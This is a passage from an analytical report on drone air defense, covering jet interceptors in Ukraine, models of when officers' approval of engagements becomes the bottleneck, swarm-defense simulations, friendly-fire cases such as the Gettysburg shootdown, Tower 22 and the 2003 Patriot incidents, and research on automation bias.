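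Ukrainian forces showed jets being shot down by six different means within 13 days that month, including the ground robot, a laser and an F-16's cannon (Katola (2026), in *From laser to F-16 cannon*). A presidential adviser said it was too early to discuss mass production of the laser. Neither the robot nor the laser can yet account for more than a tiny share of the jets, and a turret, like a truck-mounted gun, struggles against any drone flying at an altitude of two or three kilometres.

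### Jet-powered interceptors

MaXon's interceptor reaches 300 km/h for a few minutes, while Russia's Geran-4 cruises at 350 to 500 km/h. In June 2026 the head of a Ukrainian defense industry association told Janes that at least two companies were testing jet-powered interceptors. Rozouvan (2026) reported in *Ukrainian companies developing jet-powered interceptor UAVs* that one had just shot down a Geran, though a propeller-driven one.

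The Alexa Spatium, in service since August, launches from a catapult and can fly either to coordinates the crew enters beforehand or under direct guidance, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine's First Jet Interceptor Enters Service*. It finds targets with television and infrared equipment. By 30 August the defense ministry had four candidates that could shoot down jets and wanted thousands of units (Militarnyi's *Ukraine Tests Four Interceptors to Counter Jet-Powered Geran Drones* (2026)). In early September two Air Force units were flying another jet interceptor, the Griffen, and about twenty firms were competing, Mukhina (2026) wrote in *Twenty Ukrainian firms are racing to catch Russia's jet-powered Shaheds*. Later that month, a faster version of Wild Hornets' Sting made its first kills against jets.

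These interceptors worked, but in very small numbers. On 12 October, a charity that supplies the 1020th Anti-Aircraft Missile and Artillery Brigade announced that the brigade had shot down a Geran-5 flying at 430 km/h, the second such kill with the charity's equipment (Safronov (2026), in *1020th Brigade's Jet Drone Shoots Down Geran-5 at 430 km/h*). Ukraine destroyed 2,688 jet drones that month with all types of weapons. A military spokesperson had warned in September that scaling up would be the harder job (Mukhina (2026), in *Credit to the Russians, they know how to scale*).

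Jet-powered interceptors still depend on their crews. Safronov reports that the crew's experience matters as much as the technology. One reason is that an interceptor flying at 450 km/h is only 20 km/h faster than a Geran-5 flying at 430 km/h, so it takes three minutes to close a one-kilometre gap. The crew has to launch early and put the interceptor ahead of the Geran, which requires a good radar track and good judgment.

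If an interceptor and a jet-powered Geran meet head-on, they close at 880 km/h, or 244 metres a second. If the video link and the pilot together take half a second to respond, the gap shrinks by 122 metres in that time, compared with 16 metres when an interceptor at 300 km/h chases a propeller-driven Shahed from behind. Software that steers the last stretch is therefore close to a necessity against jets. Software doesn't need to choose the target for the same reason, because a person can do that while the Geran is still a track on a radar screen.

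### Why automate, and why keep a person

Developers' most convincing reason for automating is the shortage of pilots. SkyFall says it can build 50,000 interceptors a month, and that training enough people to fly them is harder. Ukraine's current pilots are on duty around the clock. Automatic flight eases the shortage because it takes less skill. CSIS found that soldiers could learn to use drones with autonomous functions in 30 minutes to a day.

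Jamming is another reason. CSIS reports that autonomous navigation raised the success rate of Ukrainian strike drones from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent, because a drone that steers itself doesn't need a constant radio link. Interceptors have less to gain from autonomy. Strike drones attack ground targets, where jamming can be intense, and hand-flown interceptors already succeed about two times in three. But interceptors also depend on a vulnerable link. Hrytseniuk said Ukrainian pilots can now fly them from anywhere in the world, but restrictions on American satellite services in October exposed how much Ukraine relies on those services, according to Euronews' *Ukraine improves drone interception rates despite Starlink disruptions* (2026).

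Automation helps less with fog. MaXon found in trials that ordinary interceptors worked well in good weather and much worse in bad, and gave this as a reason to remove the pilot. Its autopilot can fly through cloud toward a radar track, but its terminal guidance relies on a camera and fails if fog hides the Shahed. MaXon plans to add a small radar of the kind used in cars, which it was still developing in February with a European car-industry partner. Russian crews have also fitted Shaheds with rear-facing infrared lamps to blind thermal cameras, which hinders software as much as a pilot.

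Military commanders and officials at companies like SkyFall stress that a human confirms each kill, and DroneXL reports that they admit this is now an ethical choice rather than a technical requirement. Zelensky has warned that autonomous weapons bring risks as well as opportunities.

The remaining technical reason to keep a pilot in the decision applies mainly to ground targets, because software still can't reliably tell friendly soldiers from enemy ones by camera. When SkyFall tested software that finds vehicles and people, its own staff posed as Russian soldiers and the drone waited for the pilot's order. A Shahed is much easier to recognize because few other aircraft have its shape, though Ukrainian jets and interceptors fly in the same airspace.

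## When does human approval become the bottleneck?

Approval becomes the bottleneck when crews can start interceptions faster than officers can check targets. That seldom happens while pilots fly the interceptors by hand, because each interception takes a pilot minutes and each approval takes an officer seconds. Once the interceptors fly themselves, one officer holds up a dozen operators. Adding officers, or letting one officer approve several targets at once, removes most of the delay. A large, coordinated swarm would strain such a defense much more, as would any drone that nobody detects until it is a few seconds away.

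### Twelve crews and one officer

A simple model shows where the limit lies. Its numbers are illustrative, and a real unit's would vary with weather, training and terrain.

Suppose radar detects a wave of drones 40 kilometres away. Propeller-driven Shaheds flying at 185 km/h would arrive in about 13 minutes, and jet-powered drones flying at 500 km/h in 4.8 minutes. Twelve crews are waiting with hand-flown interceptors, and each interception takes four minutes from takeoff to result. One officer takes 10 seconds per track to judge whether it is hostile and approve an interception.

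Against propeller drones, each of the twelve crews has time for three interception attempts in 13 minutes, or 36 in total. Against jets, each crew has time for only one, or 12 in total. The officer could approve about 78 targets in the longer time and 29 in the shorter, so the crews reach their limit first in both cases. At the 68 percent success rate that Zelensky gave, they would stop about 24 propeller drones or 8 jets. Most of a 50-drone wave would get past, and on these totals faster approval would not help.

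The comparison depends on surprisingly little. If *c* crews each need a time *t* per interception, together they start a new one every *t*/*c*, here every 20 seconds. An officer who needs a time *a* per target keeps up as long as

*a* < *t* / *c*.

A shorter warning cuts the crews' attempts and the officer's approvals by the same proportion, so faster drones alone don't make approval the bottleneck, but a slower officer does. At 30 seconds per target, the officer would approve attacks on about 26 propeller drones in the time the crews could attack 36.

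The totals don't show the delay at the start of the attack. Suppose the whole wave appears at once and no crew may take off until the officer approves its target. The twelfth crew then waits two minutes. Against propeller drones, only five crews still have time for a third attempt, so the total number of attempts falls from 36 to 29. Against jets, only the first four crews finish in time, so waiting for approval eliminates two-thirds of the attempts, even though the officer could have approved 29 targets in all.

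Crews can avoid the approval queue by launching interceptors as soon as the track appears and having the officer approve targets during the climb. MaXon's operators near Kharkiv already work in roughly this order. If an interceptor takes off and gets no approval, the defense loses some battery charge.

### When software flies the interceptors

Now suppose software does the flying, so each operator is busy for only 30 seconds per launch. The same twelve people can make roughly 300 attempts against propeller drones, or 110 against jets. The officer can still approve only 78 or 29, so approval becomes the bottleneck. The operators start a new interception every 2.5 seconds, and it would take four officers to keep up.

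By the inequality above, approval becomes the bottleneck when operators spend less than two minutes on each interception. Ukraine's current technology is probably near that point. *Multi-drone control* (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, 2026) describes a system for cargo drones in which the operator marks an area on a map, software plans routes for the whole group, and the operator takes manual control of each drone only in the final minutes. An interceptor pilot who spent 30 seconds on the launch and one minute on the final approach could make eight attempts in 13 minutes. Twelve such pilots could make 96 attempts, or 36 against jets, a little more than one officer could approve.

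Ukraine has strong reasons to keep increasing the number of drones each operator controls. *One pilot, five bombers* (Mukhina, 2026) describes a Ukrainian unit that assigns a single operator to a raid by five bomber drones because soldiers are scarce. Each increase saves pilots but gives the approving officer more to do.

The launch totals are upper limits, because an interceptor launched in the last minutes cannot reach its drone in time, and 300 attempts require 300 interceptors on launchers in the right place. A wave of 50 drones is a more realistic test. With a 68 percent success rate and up to three tries at each drone, the defense would use about 70 interceptors. One officer has time to approve launches against all 50 if they are propeller drones, but against only 29 if they are jets. The other 21 jets would get through even though interceptors were ready to launch, so human approval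 would be the bottleneck in that case.

### What a second officer changes

A second officer can double or halve the number of approvals, depending on the rules the two must follow. The table uses the same 10 seconds per check.

| Arrangement | Propeller drones | Jets |
|---|---|---|
| One officer | 78 | 29 |
| Both must approve, one after the other, before either moves on | 39 | 14 |
| Both must approve, but the first moves on while the second checks | 77 | 28 |
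| Both must approve, checking at the same time | 67 | 25 |
| Each officer takes half of the drones | 156 | 58 |
| One officer approves groups of five | 389 | 144 |

Requiring two approvals in strict sequence halves the number of drones that can be approved. If the first officer moves on to the next drone while the second checks, the pair loses only about 10 seconds over the whole attack. If both officers check the same drone at the same time, they are a little slower than one officer working alone, because they must wait for the slower check. If each check takes from 5 to 15 seconds, the slower one takes 11.7 seconds on average.

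Even the worst of these arrangements provides slightly more approvals than twelve hand-flying crews can use, which is only 36 or 12. A commander with such crews can therefore require a second opinion and still stop almost as many drones, provided the crews take off early. With software-flown interceptors, two officers who divide the wave between them could approve attacks on 58 jets, more than the 50 in the wave.

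Approving drones in groups gives the largest gain, but 10 seconds for a group of five leaves two seconds per drone, which is hardly enough to notice one that doesn't belong. An operator may not be able to sustain even 10 seconds per drone for 78 decisions in a row. *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating drone operations, reports on field studies by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, in which one person could supervise 100 robots, but that person's measured workload repeatedly crossed the threshold for overload. Supervising robots differs from judging radar tracks, but both wear down the operator's attention.

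### The last three kilometres

A person has much less time to approve gunfire. If a machine gun beside the power station can reach three kilometres, a propeller drone approaching at 185 km/h is in range for 58 seconds, and a jet drone at 500 km/h for 22 seconds. A crew that needs 10 seconds to aim and fire at each drone can engage five propeller drones or two jet drones. If it also had to wait 10 seconds for approval each time, it could engage only two propeller drones or one jet drone.

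An officer can remove that wait by approving early, because a drone that reaches the gun has usually been on radar for minutes, and over Ukraine often for much longer. A propeller drone takes 97 minutes to fly 300 kilometres, and a jet drone at 500 km/h takes 36. If the track is unbroken, one approval can cover every layer of the defense, and the gun crew only has to confirm that the object in its sights is the tracked drone.

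Asking a command post for approval does not work when the gun crew is the first to see the drone, because it came in below the radar or from behind a hill. The crew may then have as little as six seconds, the figure Katola reported, and a jet at 500 km/h covers about 830 metres in that time. That is too short to call and get an answer, so either the soldier at the gun decides alone or a machine does. Ship crews under missile attack face the same choice in engagements of 9 to 20 seconds.

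### A war game with six drone attacks

Pettyjohn and Campbell studied larger attacks in a 2025 tabletop exercise, a war game in which players plan on maps. They set it on day 42 of a war between the United States and China over Taiwan, after both sides had used up most of their advanced long-range missiles and interceptors. Three teams acting as American planners each placed their forces and wrote air defense plans, then faced six scripted attacks. The American force had cannons with improved ammunition, interceptor drones, jammers, and limited numbers of lasers and microwave weapons.

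Half of the attacks targeted Marines on Yonaguni, a small Japanese island near Taiwan, and half targeted American air bases on Mindanao in the Philippines. The last column of the table applies the model's 10 seconds per approval and is not from the exercise.

| Target | Attack | One officer would need |
|---|---|---|
| Yonaguni | 18 propeller drones in three salvos, two minutes apart | 1 minute per salvo |
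| Yonaguni | Small attack drones launched from an uncrewed boat | Depends on the number |
| Yonaguni | A coordinated swarm of about 220 small drones | 37 minutes |
| Mindanao | 20 jet drones in four salvos, one minute apart | 50 seconds per salvo |
| Mindanao | 35 jet drones, four cruise missiles and a ballistic missile | Nearly 7 minutes |
| Mindanao | 30 coordinated jet drones launched together | 5 minutes |

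One officer could keep up with both attacks that came in timed salvos. The 30 coordinated jets would need slightly more time than the model's 4.8 minutes, and one officer could not come close to keeping up with the swarm of 220. Five larger drones in that swarm each carried four small ones, and the other 200 flew on their own with three-pound bombs.

On Yonaguni, which covers less than 11 square miles, the defenses could protect one another, and the teams had plenty for the first two attacks. The bases on Mindanao are about 100 miles apart, so each needed its own short-range defenses, and there were not enough for all of them.

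Pettyjohn and Campbell concluded that any defense that handles drones one by one will saturate at some point, because it will either run out of interceptors or fail to re-aim before the next drone hits. Neither failure is caused by slow approval. They also call for software that matches weapons to targets across the whole defense, because operators would not finish all the steps by hand for dozens of drones. An officer could still approve the targets that such software proposes.

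The teams planned against imaginary drones, so the exercise cannot show how many of the 220 would have got through. The designers also chose the attacks and deliberately made some very hard. The small drones in the swarm, unlike Shaheds, are also light enough for high-power microwaves to stop many at once, though Pettyjohn and Campbell expect China to shield some of its drones.

A microwave weapon would also shorten approval, because an officer could make one decision about everything in a part of the sky instead of 220 decisions that would take 37 minutes. The hard part would be judging what else is in the beam, since Pettyjohn warned in The Cipher Brief that the weapon could also destroy the defenders' own electronics.

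### Software that picks the targets

Officers also have to decide which weapon goes after which drone, a problem researchers call weapon-target assignment. *Generalized Intelligence for Tactical Decision-Making* (2025) notes that its general form is NP-complete, which means that no known method is sure to find the best answer quickly as the numbers grow. If each of 12 interceptors can go after any of 50 drones, there are 50¹², or about 240 billion billion, possible assignments. Neither officers nor software can check them all, but software can find good ones in a moment, and in simulations these make a large difference.

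Allen (2026), in *Game-Theoretic Drone Swarm Defense*, simulated 8 to 12 intruders attacking 4 to 8 sites, flying at about the speed of a propeller-driven Shahed. Each interceptor could stop one intruder, and there were always at least as many interceptors as intruders. In the simplest scheme, every interceptor chased the nearest intruder. When the intruders made evasive turns, this scheme stopped 80 percent of them, but it stopped every intruder in only 14.6 percent of the runs, because several interceptors often chased the same drone while another flew through.

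The second scheme gave each interceptor a reward of 1 for covering an intruder that no other interceptor was chasing and only 0.1 for doubling up, minus up to 0.25 for distance. Covering a new intruder always scored at least 0.75, so the software never doubled up while one was still uncovered. This scheme stopped every intruder in 94.6 percent of runs. A third scheme, which planned against an opponent trying its best to escape, reached 96.8 percent. Nearly all of the gain came from not sending two interceptors after one drone. A human coordinator could also manage this with a dozen drones, but probably not with a hundred.

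Allen notes that the simulation assumes a flat world, a coordinator that sees everything and can always contact every interceptor, and interceptors that are faster than the intruders. The intruders turn at preset times and never react to a pursuer. The simulation advances in one-second steps and, to compensate, can count a hit from up to about 100 metres away. The results provide little evidence about jets, which Allen left out because the model could not simulate such fast encounters realistically.

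Assignment software of this kind revises its pairings of interceptors and targets whenever a drone goes down. If an officer had to approve each pairing, every revision would restart the queue of approvals. If the officer instead approves each target and leaves the choice of interceptor to the software, revisions need no further approval, and a person still decides what the defense may attack.

Palmas (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Decision-Level Interception Prioritization in Drone Swarm Defense*, trained a neural network by trial and error to rank 50 attacking drones for four guns. Across 500 simulated attacks, damage averaged 41 percent of the possible total, compared with 52 percent under a hand-written rule. Much of the benefit probably came from the guns spending less time swinging between targets, since the share of time they spent tracking a target rose from 53 to 67 percent.

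Palmas describes the network as recommending a ranking that a human operator approves or changes. But the simulated arena is only 200 metres across, and a drone covers 130 metres in about 4 to 13 seconds, depending on its speed, so an operator could approve very little in that time. The attackers also follow routes set in advance. Even the better software let through 41 percent of the possible damage, because four guns were too few for 50 drones.

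*Critical Infrastructure Defense Against Aerial Swarms Under Sensing Uncertainty* (Pandey and Muniraj, 2026) simulates six defending drones against ten attackers, with software that kept revising which defender chased which attacker. Sensors mattered more than anything else. The defenders stopped 99.9 percent of the attackers over 5,000 runs with perfect detection, but 85.6 percent when detection missed some attackers or placed them wrongly. In both cases the defenders had a large advantage, since they flew at least 3.5 times as fast as the attackers and could each stop more than one. Six interceptors that destroy themselves on impact could have stopped at most six of the ten.

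A fourth study concerns decisions that people can make well before an attack. In *Defending a City from Multi-Drone Attacks*, Mutzari, Deb and colleagues (2025) computed where to station defending drones over 80 real cities, assuming the attacker knows the overall strategy and picks the best response. Their method cut the expected loss by a factor of 2.84 on average, compared with a simple rule. The improvement was much smaller, about a third, in six cities where security experts had rated the value of different sites.

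The method took up to 3.5 hours of computing for the largest city, with only four drones on each side in the main experiments. At that speed it is a planning tool, and an officer would have hours to approve its plan. The defenders learned an attacker's location only after its first strike, and each attacker could strike up to four times, which a Shahed cannot do.

None of these four studies included a person in its simulation, so none measures how many drones get through because someone has to approve the shots. They do show the benefit of assigning weapons to targets well, and an officer can approve targets without losing that benefit.

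### If the drones cooperate

A swarm in the strict sense, whose drones coordinate with each other, would first change the timing of an attack. If 100 drones arrive over two hours, an officer needs to approve one engagement every 72 seconds. If 100 jet-powered drones arrive together, the officer has 2.9 seconds for each. Planners can already time a massed raid to arrive together, but wind, jamming and losses spread it out. Drones that exchange positions could wait for stragglers and correct their timing on the way.

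The drones could also turn away from the gun named in an approval, which would make that approval useless. In the model, if a third of approvals need repeating for this reason, the number of jets one officer can handle falls from 29 to 19. Approving only the target avoids the repetition, as long as the software can still tell the drones apart. When many drones cross paths in a tight group, the radar may swap their tracks, and an approval could then pass from one object to another. This is harmless if everything in the group is hostile, but the defenders could shoot down their own interceptors if those are flying among the drones.

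Cooperating drones would also waste the defenders' ammunition. They would send a few drones ahead as bait, and when the defenders shot one down, another would take over its task. The two autonomous attacks in the tabletop exercise used networks of cooperating drones that keep passing messages when one is lost. These tactics would hurt a fully automatic defense too, because its guns must still re-aim and its launchers still run empty.

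It is unclear how soon a defender will face this. In late 2025 The Cipher Brief quoted Mike Studeman, a retired American admiral, calling true swarms in complex fighting "probably a bridge too far today". Samuel Bendett, a specialist in military drones, told the site that the parts exist but nobody has yet put them together for a battlefield that keeps changing. He also thought a fixed target would be easier for a swarm. Shahed-type drones attack fixed targets such as power stations and air bases, so the obstacle may be smaller for them than for drones hunting troops at the front. Marc Lange, who tests interceptor drones, expects Russia to use video from its strikes to train software that flies jet-powered Gerans in coordinated groups. That is one engineer's guess, but Russia already has the radio links such groups would need.

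### What runs out first

Advocates of autonomous engagement argue that no person can keep up with the worst attacks, such as the simultaneous waves and swarms described above. They also point to the radio links that carry an officer's approval to the weapon, which can be jammed. Remote crews of the kind MaXon plans would save people but make every launch depend on a link.

If a person approves the target before takeoff or early in the flight, the interceptor depends less on its communications link, because it can continue toward that target after losing the link. *GURU* describes DARPA trials in which one commander supervised several aircraft with communications offline and no satellite navigation. If the link fails before approval, a remotely operated launcher cannot fire, but an automatic one could. The automatic launcher would need its own radar, however, because the same failure would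 cut off the shared radar picture. At a site with its own radar, a commander with enough soldiers could also station someone to approve the shots.

The main argument against autonomy is that sensors, interceptors and crews reach their limits before the approving officer does. In the two minutes of radar warning at most American bases in Iraq and Syria, an officer could approve 12 targets, but a crew that needs four minutes could not finish one interception. Detecting drones earlier would give both more time. Pandey and Muniraj's result also fits this argument, since their software lost 14 percentage points to poor sensing even though it did not wait for human approval.

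Defenders get more warning when drones fly high than when they fly low. A radar on a 20-metre mast can in principle detect a drone at an altitude of two kilometres from about 200 kilometres away, though many radars are too weak to detect a Shahed at that distance. At 500 km/h, that would give 24 minutes of warning, enough for one officer to approve 144 jet drones as targets.

The shortage of interceptors is clearer for jets. Lange pointed out that no interceptor drone in large-scale production could deal with them, which left Ukraine relying on F-16s and shoulder-fired missiles.

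The reply is convincing for the raids so far but weaker as a forecast, because Ukraine is working on every one of these shortages. Once launchers are full and software does the flying, approval becomes the next bottleneck. Of the remedies, longer warning gives both the crews and the officer more time, but automatic flight increases the number of targets waiting for a decision without giving the officer more time.

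Human approval will probably become the bottleneck first where warning is short and there are few people. A warship at sea has no friendly territory in front of it and nowhere to put a second row of launchers. The U.S. Navy plans to equip destroyers with two jet-powered interceptors, the Coyote and the larger Roadrunner, which Pettyjohn and Campbell say can circle overhead and intercept drones automatically. They expect this to leave the ship's weapons officer with fewer decisions.

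## Which mistakes come from people, and which from automation?

Most of the documented shootings of friendly aircraft involve mistakes by both people and automation. A machine labels the aircraft as a threat, or fails to label it as friendly, and a person trusts the display and fires. In at least one case, in Iraq in 2003, a missile battery in automatic mode launched without anyone ordering it to. People on duty at Tower 22 in Jordan made the opposite mistake when they dismissed an attack drone that the radar had detected, and three American soldiers were killed. Requiring a person's approval prevents errors mainly when that person has information the machine lacks, and it prevents fewer late in a long night of nearly identical decisions.

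### Who fired on the F-15Es over Kuwait?

A Kuwaiti pilot probably shot down three American F-15E fighters by mistake over Kuwait on the morning of 2 March 2026. All six crew members ejected safely. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) blamed "Kuwaiti air defenses", and many people assumed that a ground missile battery had fired. Two days later the *Wall Street Journal* reported, citing three people familiar with the first accounts, that a single Kuwaiti F/A-18 had launched three missiles and hit all three jets.

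According to TWZ's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible For Shooting Down Three USAF F-15E Strike Eagles* (2026), the damage fits the account that one Kuwaiti fighter shot down all three jets. One F-15E fell with its engines on fire and its tail fins missing, which looks more like damage from a small missile fired from behind than from a large one fired from the ground. AVweb's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es* reports that Air & Space Forces Magazine's sources also pointed to a Kuwaiti fighter. But Binnie's report on Iranian pilots' claims about the incident, from June or later, called the one-fighter account uncorroborated. None of these accounts mentions an automatic mode.

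It is unclear what the pilot's instruments showed or how long he had to decide. The Aviationist's *Unverified Video Showing Kuwaiti F/A-18 Engaging U.S. F-15E Raises New Questions* (2026) describes footage in which, if it is genuine, the Kuwaiti jet seems close enough for its pilot to recognize an F-15 by eye. But he had reason to expect enemy aircraft, since CENTCOM's statement lists Iranian aircraft among that day's attackers. In the same week, a Qatari fighter shot down two Iranian bombers on their way to Al Udeid, according to TWZ's *Kuwaiti F/A-18's Triple Friendly Fire Shootdown Gets Stranger By The Day*.

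Iranian drones were crossing into Kuwait at the time, and one hit a base and killed six Americans. Kuwait's defenders therefore made both kinds of mistake in the same attack, firing on friendly jets and letting an enemy drone through. The most useful automation here would have been a working exchange of identification signals. Military aircraft carry a system called identification friend or foe (IFF), in which one radio sends a coded question and a friendly aircraft's transponder answers automatically. A ground controller who knew where the American jets were could also have prevented the shots.

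An American F-16 crashed near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December 2026, after Iran launched drones and missiles at ships and American forces in the area. The pilot survived. CENTCOM's preliminary finding was "incorrect targeting" by another American aircraft (Slayton, 2026, *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after 'incorrect targeting'*). CENTCOM has not yet explained how the other crew came to target the F-16.

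### The cruiser that fired on its own carrier's jets

A Red Sea incident is the best documented of the recent cases because the U.S. Navy published its investigation. On the night of 21–22 December 2024, the cruiser *Gettysburg* fired two missiles at two F/A-18s returning to the carrier *Harry S. Truman*. One missile destroyed a jet after its crew had ejected. The other passed one or two plane lengths behind the second jet.

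The ship's crew mistook both jets for anti-ship cruise missiles like those the Houthis had been firing that night. Several systems that should have corrected the mistake were faulty. The data link that shares positions between ships and aircraft was down from about 6 p.m. to 9 p.m., according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), and the crew tagged the jets as "unknown". The ship's IFF equipment had failed repeatedly during the deployment, and TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the sailors on duty did not know it was out. The cruiser had also kept its radar coverage reduced until shortly before firing so that a helicopter could land.

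Investigators called the captain's decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent" and also faulted the crew for relying too much on the ship's technology, according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps*. The published accounts don't give the number of seconds he had to decide, but investigators concluded that people across the strike group had enough information and time to prevent the shooting, according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025).

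Some of that information was on other screens. A military lawyer was the first on the strike group's staff to notice something wrong, when they saw friendly markings on a track that others had identified as a missile. Then a voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." The strike group's watch officer gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes. The two launches were about a minute apart, so only a very quick order could have stopped the second.

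More automated firing would not have helped, and could have made the night worse. The crew also tracked a third F/A-18 and did not shoot, but a system programmed to engage anything labelled as a cruise missile might have. Better automated identification would have helped a great deal, and the Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting faults in the Aegis combat system, including an IFF problem that affected other ships. The simplest remedy was to ask the carrier, whose crew could have corrected the cruiser's belief that all friendly aircraft had landed.

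The two ships were not used to working that way. The *Gettysburg* had operated with the strike group on only seven of the 45 days before the shooting. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists too little joint training among the causes, along with a lack of "forceful backup", the Navy's term for subordinates speaking up when they think a superior is wrong.

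### Four minutes at Tower 22

At 5:31 a.m. on 28 January 2024, an unknown object approaching from the south appeared on a screen in the operations center of Tower 22. The crew was using the base's best camera to follow an American drone that was coming in to land. At 5:35 the unknown object, an attack drone, hit the sleeping quarters, killing three soldiers and wounding more than 70.

The Army's full investigation, which The Washington Post (2025) obtained, found that the radar had detected the drone. The Intercept (2024) had earlier reported a preliminary finding that nobody detected it. Soldiers on the shift told investigators they had seen two objects and judged them to be birds or too far away to matter. Their radar could not classify objects as drones. They were working a 12-hour night shift under an enlisted leader and did not feel they had the authority to make big decisions. About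 90 minutes earlier, they had received a warning that militias were discussing an attack on social media.

Automatic firing could not have saved Tower 22, because the base had no weapon that could shoot down drones. It had only jammers, which were useless against the militias' drones. Four months before the attack, the Army command for the region had turned down the base's requests for such a weapon and for a better radar.

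Four minutes was enough time for the crew to sound the alarm. A siren that went off automatically for any unidentified object heading for the base would have sent people to the bunkers, and a false alarm would only have disturbed their sleep. But older radars at the American bases showed dozens of false tracks, and soldiers woken every night because of birds soon stop getting up. The automatic siren would have needed a radar that can tell a drone from a bird, which the base had asked for.

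After the attack on Tower 22, the Army cut the night shift to eight hours, put more leaders on duty and added training. According to an FPRI chapter on the attack (2025), simple technological fixes may not be enough in future conflicts. The missing radar and the unclear authority were both necessary for the failure at Tower 22, so fixing either one could have prevented it.

### The Patriot batteries of 2003

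During the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado on 23 March 2003 and a U.S. Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing three airmen. *Iran war* (Abraham, 2026) lists both in a history of such incidents. People decided to fire on the Tornado, while the F/A-18 engagement was close to fully automatic.

The battery's computer classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, because the jet was descending toward the battery and the software's criteria for such missiles were very broad. The Tornado did not answer the IFF query, and the British board of inquiry thought its transponder had probably failed. The battery's crew believed a missile was about to hit them and had about a minute to decide. They had no direct contact with their battalion headquarters, so they could not easily ask what else was in the sky. According to the board's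 2004 report, the Army had trained the crew to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. If they had waited, the computer would probably have changed its classification as the Tornado's path changed, but waiting would have been dangerous if the object had been a missile.

The F/A-18 was shot down because of a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre, a former soldier who writes about autonomous weapons, explains that the battalion's officer ordered the launchers made ready so that the battery could respond if necessary, but did not order it to fire. The battery was in automatic mode, and only the launchers' standby status was preventing a launch, so the system fired when the crew brought them to ready.

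The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that Patriot crews had operated their batteries largely automatically and that the Army had trained them to trust the software. That approach might suit a defense under heavy missile attack, but in Iraq the batteries faced nine threatening ballistic missiles and some 41,000 flights by friendly aircraft. The board recommended giving operators more involvement and control, supported by better displays and training.

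John Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for decades, argued in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that crews trusted the automation without understanding when it was likely to be wrong. He thought a highly automated weapon needs operators with more expertise than a manual one does, because they rarely practice the judgment they must use when the automation fails.

### What experiments show about supervising machines

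Laboratory studies have reproduced each part of this problem. In 1948 the psychologist Norman Mackworth, in *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search*, had people watch a pointer that moved one step each second around a blank dial, and press a key when it occasionally jumped twice the usual distance. They missed about 16 percent of the jumps in the first half hour and more than 25 percent in each of the next three half hours. Tower 22's crew was near the end of a watch much longer than this two-hour test.

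People also stop checking a machine that usually works. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, had 24 volunteers steer and manage fuel by hand in a flight simulator while also catching mistakes made by software that monitored the engine gauges. They caught about a third of the mistakes when the software's reliability stayed constant and about four-fifths when it kept switching between high and low. Volunteers who had only the gauges to watch caught nearly all of them, so the problem was divided attention more than laziness.

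According to that finding, the *Gettysburg*'s unreliable IFF equipment should have made its crew suspicious, but the sailors on duty did not know it had failed.

Another form of over-trust is acting on a machine's mistaken advice despite having better evidence. In Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), 80 students flew a simulator with gauges they knew were always right. Half of them also had a computer that prompted them when something needed attention. When the computer gave no prompt for an event, its users responded correctly 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for students without a computer. When it gave a wrong instruction that the gauges contradicted, its users followed it 65 percent of the time.

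Overload is easier to see because performance drops sharply. In Cummings and Guerlain's *Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles* (2007), naval personnel redirected simulated cruise missiles in flight to new targets. They could handle 8 or 12 missiles at once but did much worse with 16. They also generally did worse when they were busy more than about 70 percent of the time. The officer in the earlier model, who checks one track every 10 seconds without a pause, is busy 100 percent of the time.

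Most of these volunteers were students who risked nothing by being wrong, while air defense crews train for years, but that training may help less than one would hope. Parasuraman and Manzey's review *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010) found both complacency and bias in experts as well as novices, and concluded that neither practice nor instructions reliably prevent them. Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on identifying aircraft as friendly or hostile with advice from a person or an AI. People who knew a little about AI were the most likely to rely on it too much, and those who knew nothing about AI were slightly wary of it.

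### Is the three-hundredth approval still a judgment?

An officer has time to check 400 tracks over a night, since 10 seconds each adds up to 67 minutes. But if one of those tracks is a friendly helicopter, an officer who approves every engagement without looking will still be right 99.75 percent of the time, so a high accuracy rate does not show that the officer is evaluating the tracks.

People are also bad at spotting what they rarely see. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools in pictures that resembled airport baggage scans. When half the pictures contained a tool, the volunteers missed 7 percent of the tools. When only 1 in 100 did, they missed 30 percent. During a mass drone attack at night, friendly aircraft make up an even smaller share of what operators see.

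The value of an approval depends on how often the officer catches the machine's errors. Suppose software wrongly labels 1 friendly aircraft in 1,000 as hostile. An officer who checks independently, for instance against a list of friendly flights, and who misses 1 error in 20, reduces the rate of mistaken shots to

1/1,000 × 1/20 = 1 in 20,000.

An officer who accepts a wrong label 65 percent of the time, as the students in the simulator did, lowers the error rate only to about 1 in 1,540. The officer's signature doesn't show how often he or she accepts wrong labels. The crew that shot down the Tornado had almost nothing to check the label against except the radar that had produced it.

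An approval given late at night can still reflect the officer's own judgment, if the officer sees evidence apart from the label and is alert enough to refuse. Airport security agencies insert false images of weapons into X-rays of real bags to keep screeners alert and measure how many they catch. Commanders could test officers the same way with simulated friendly tracks, at least on quiet nights. Shorter shifts would also help, as would letting the software handle clear cases in groups and send doubtful ones to the officer one by one. However, a track the software had confidently mislabelled would then be handled in a group and not reviewed individually.

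### Why the same mistake can cost much less

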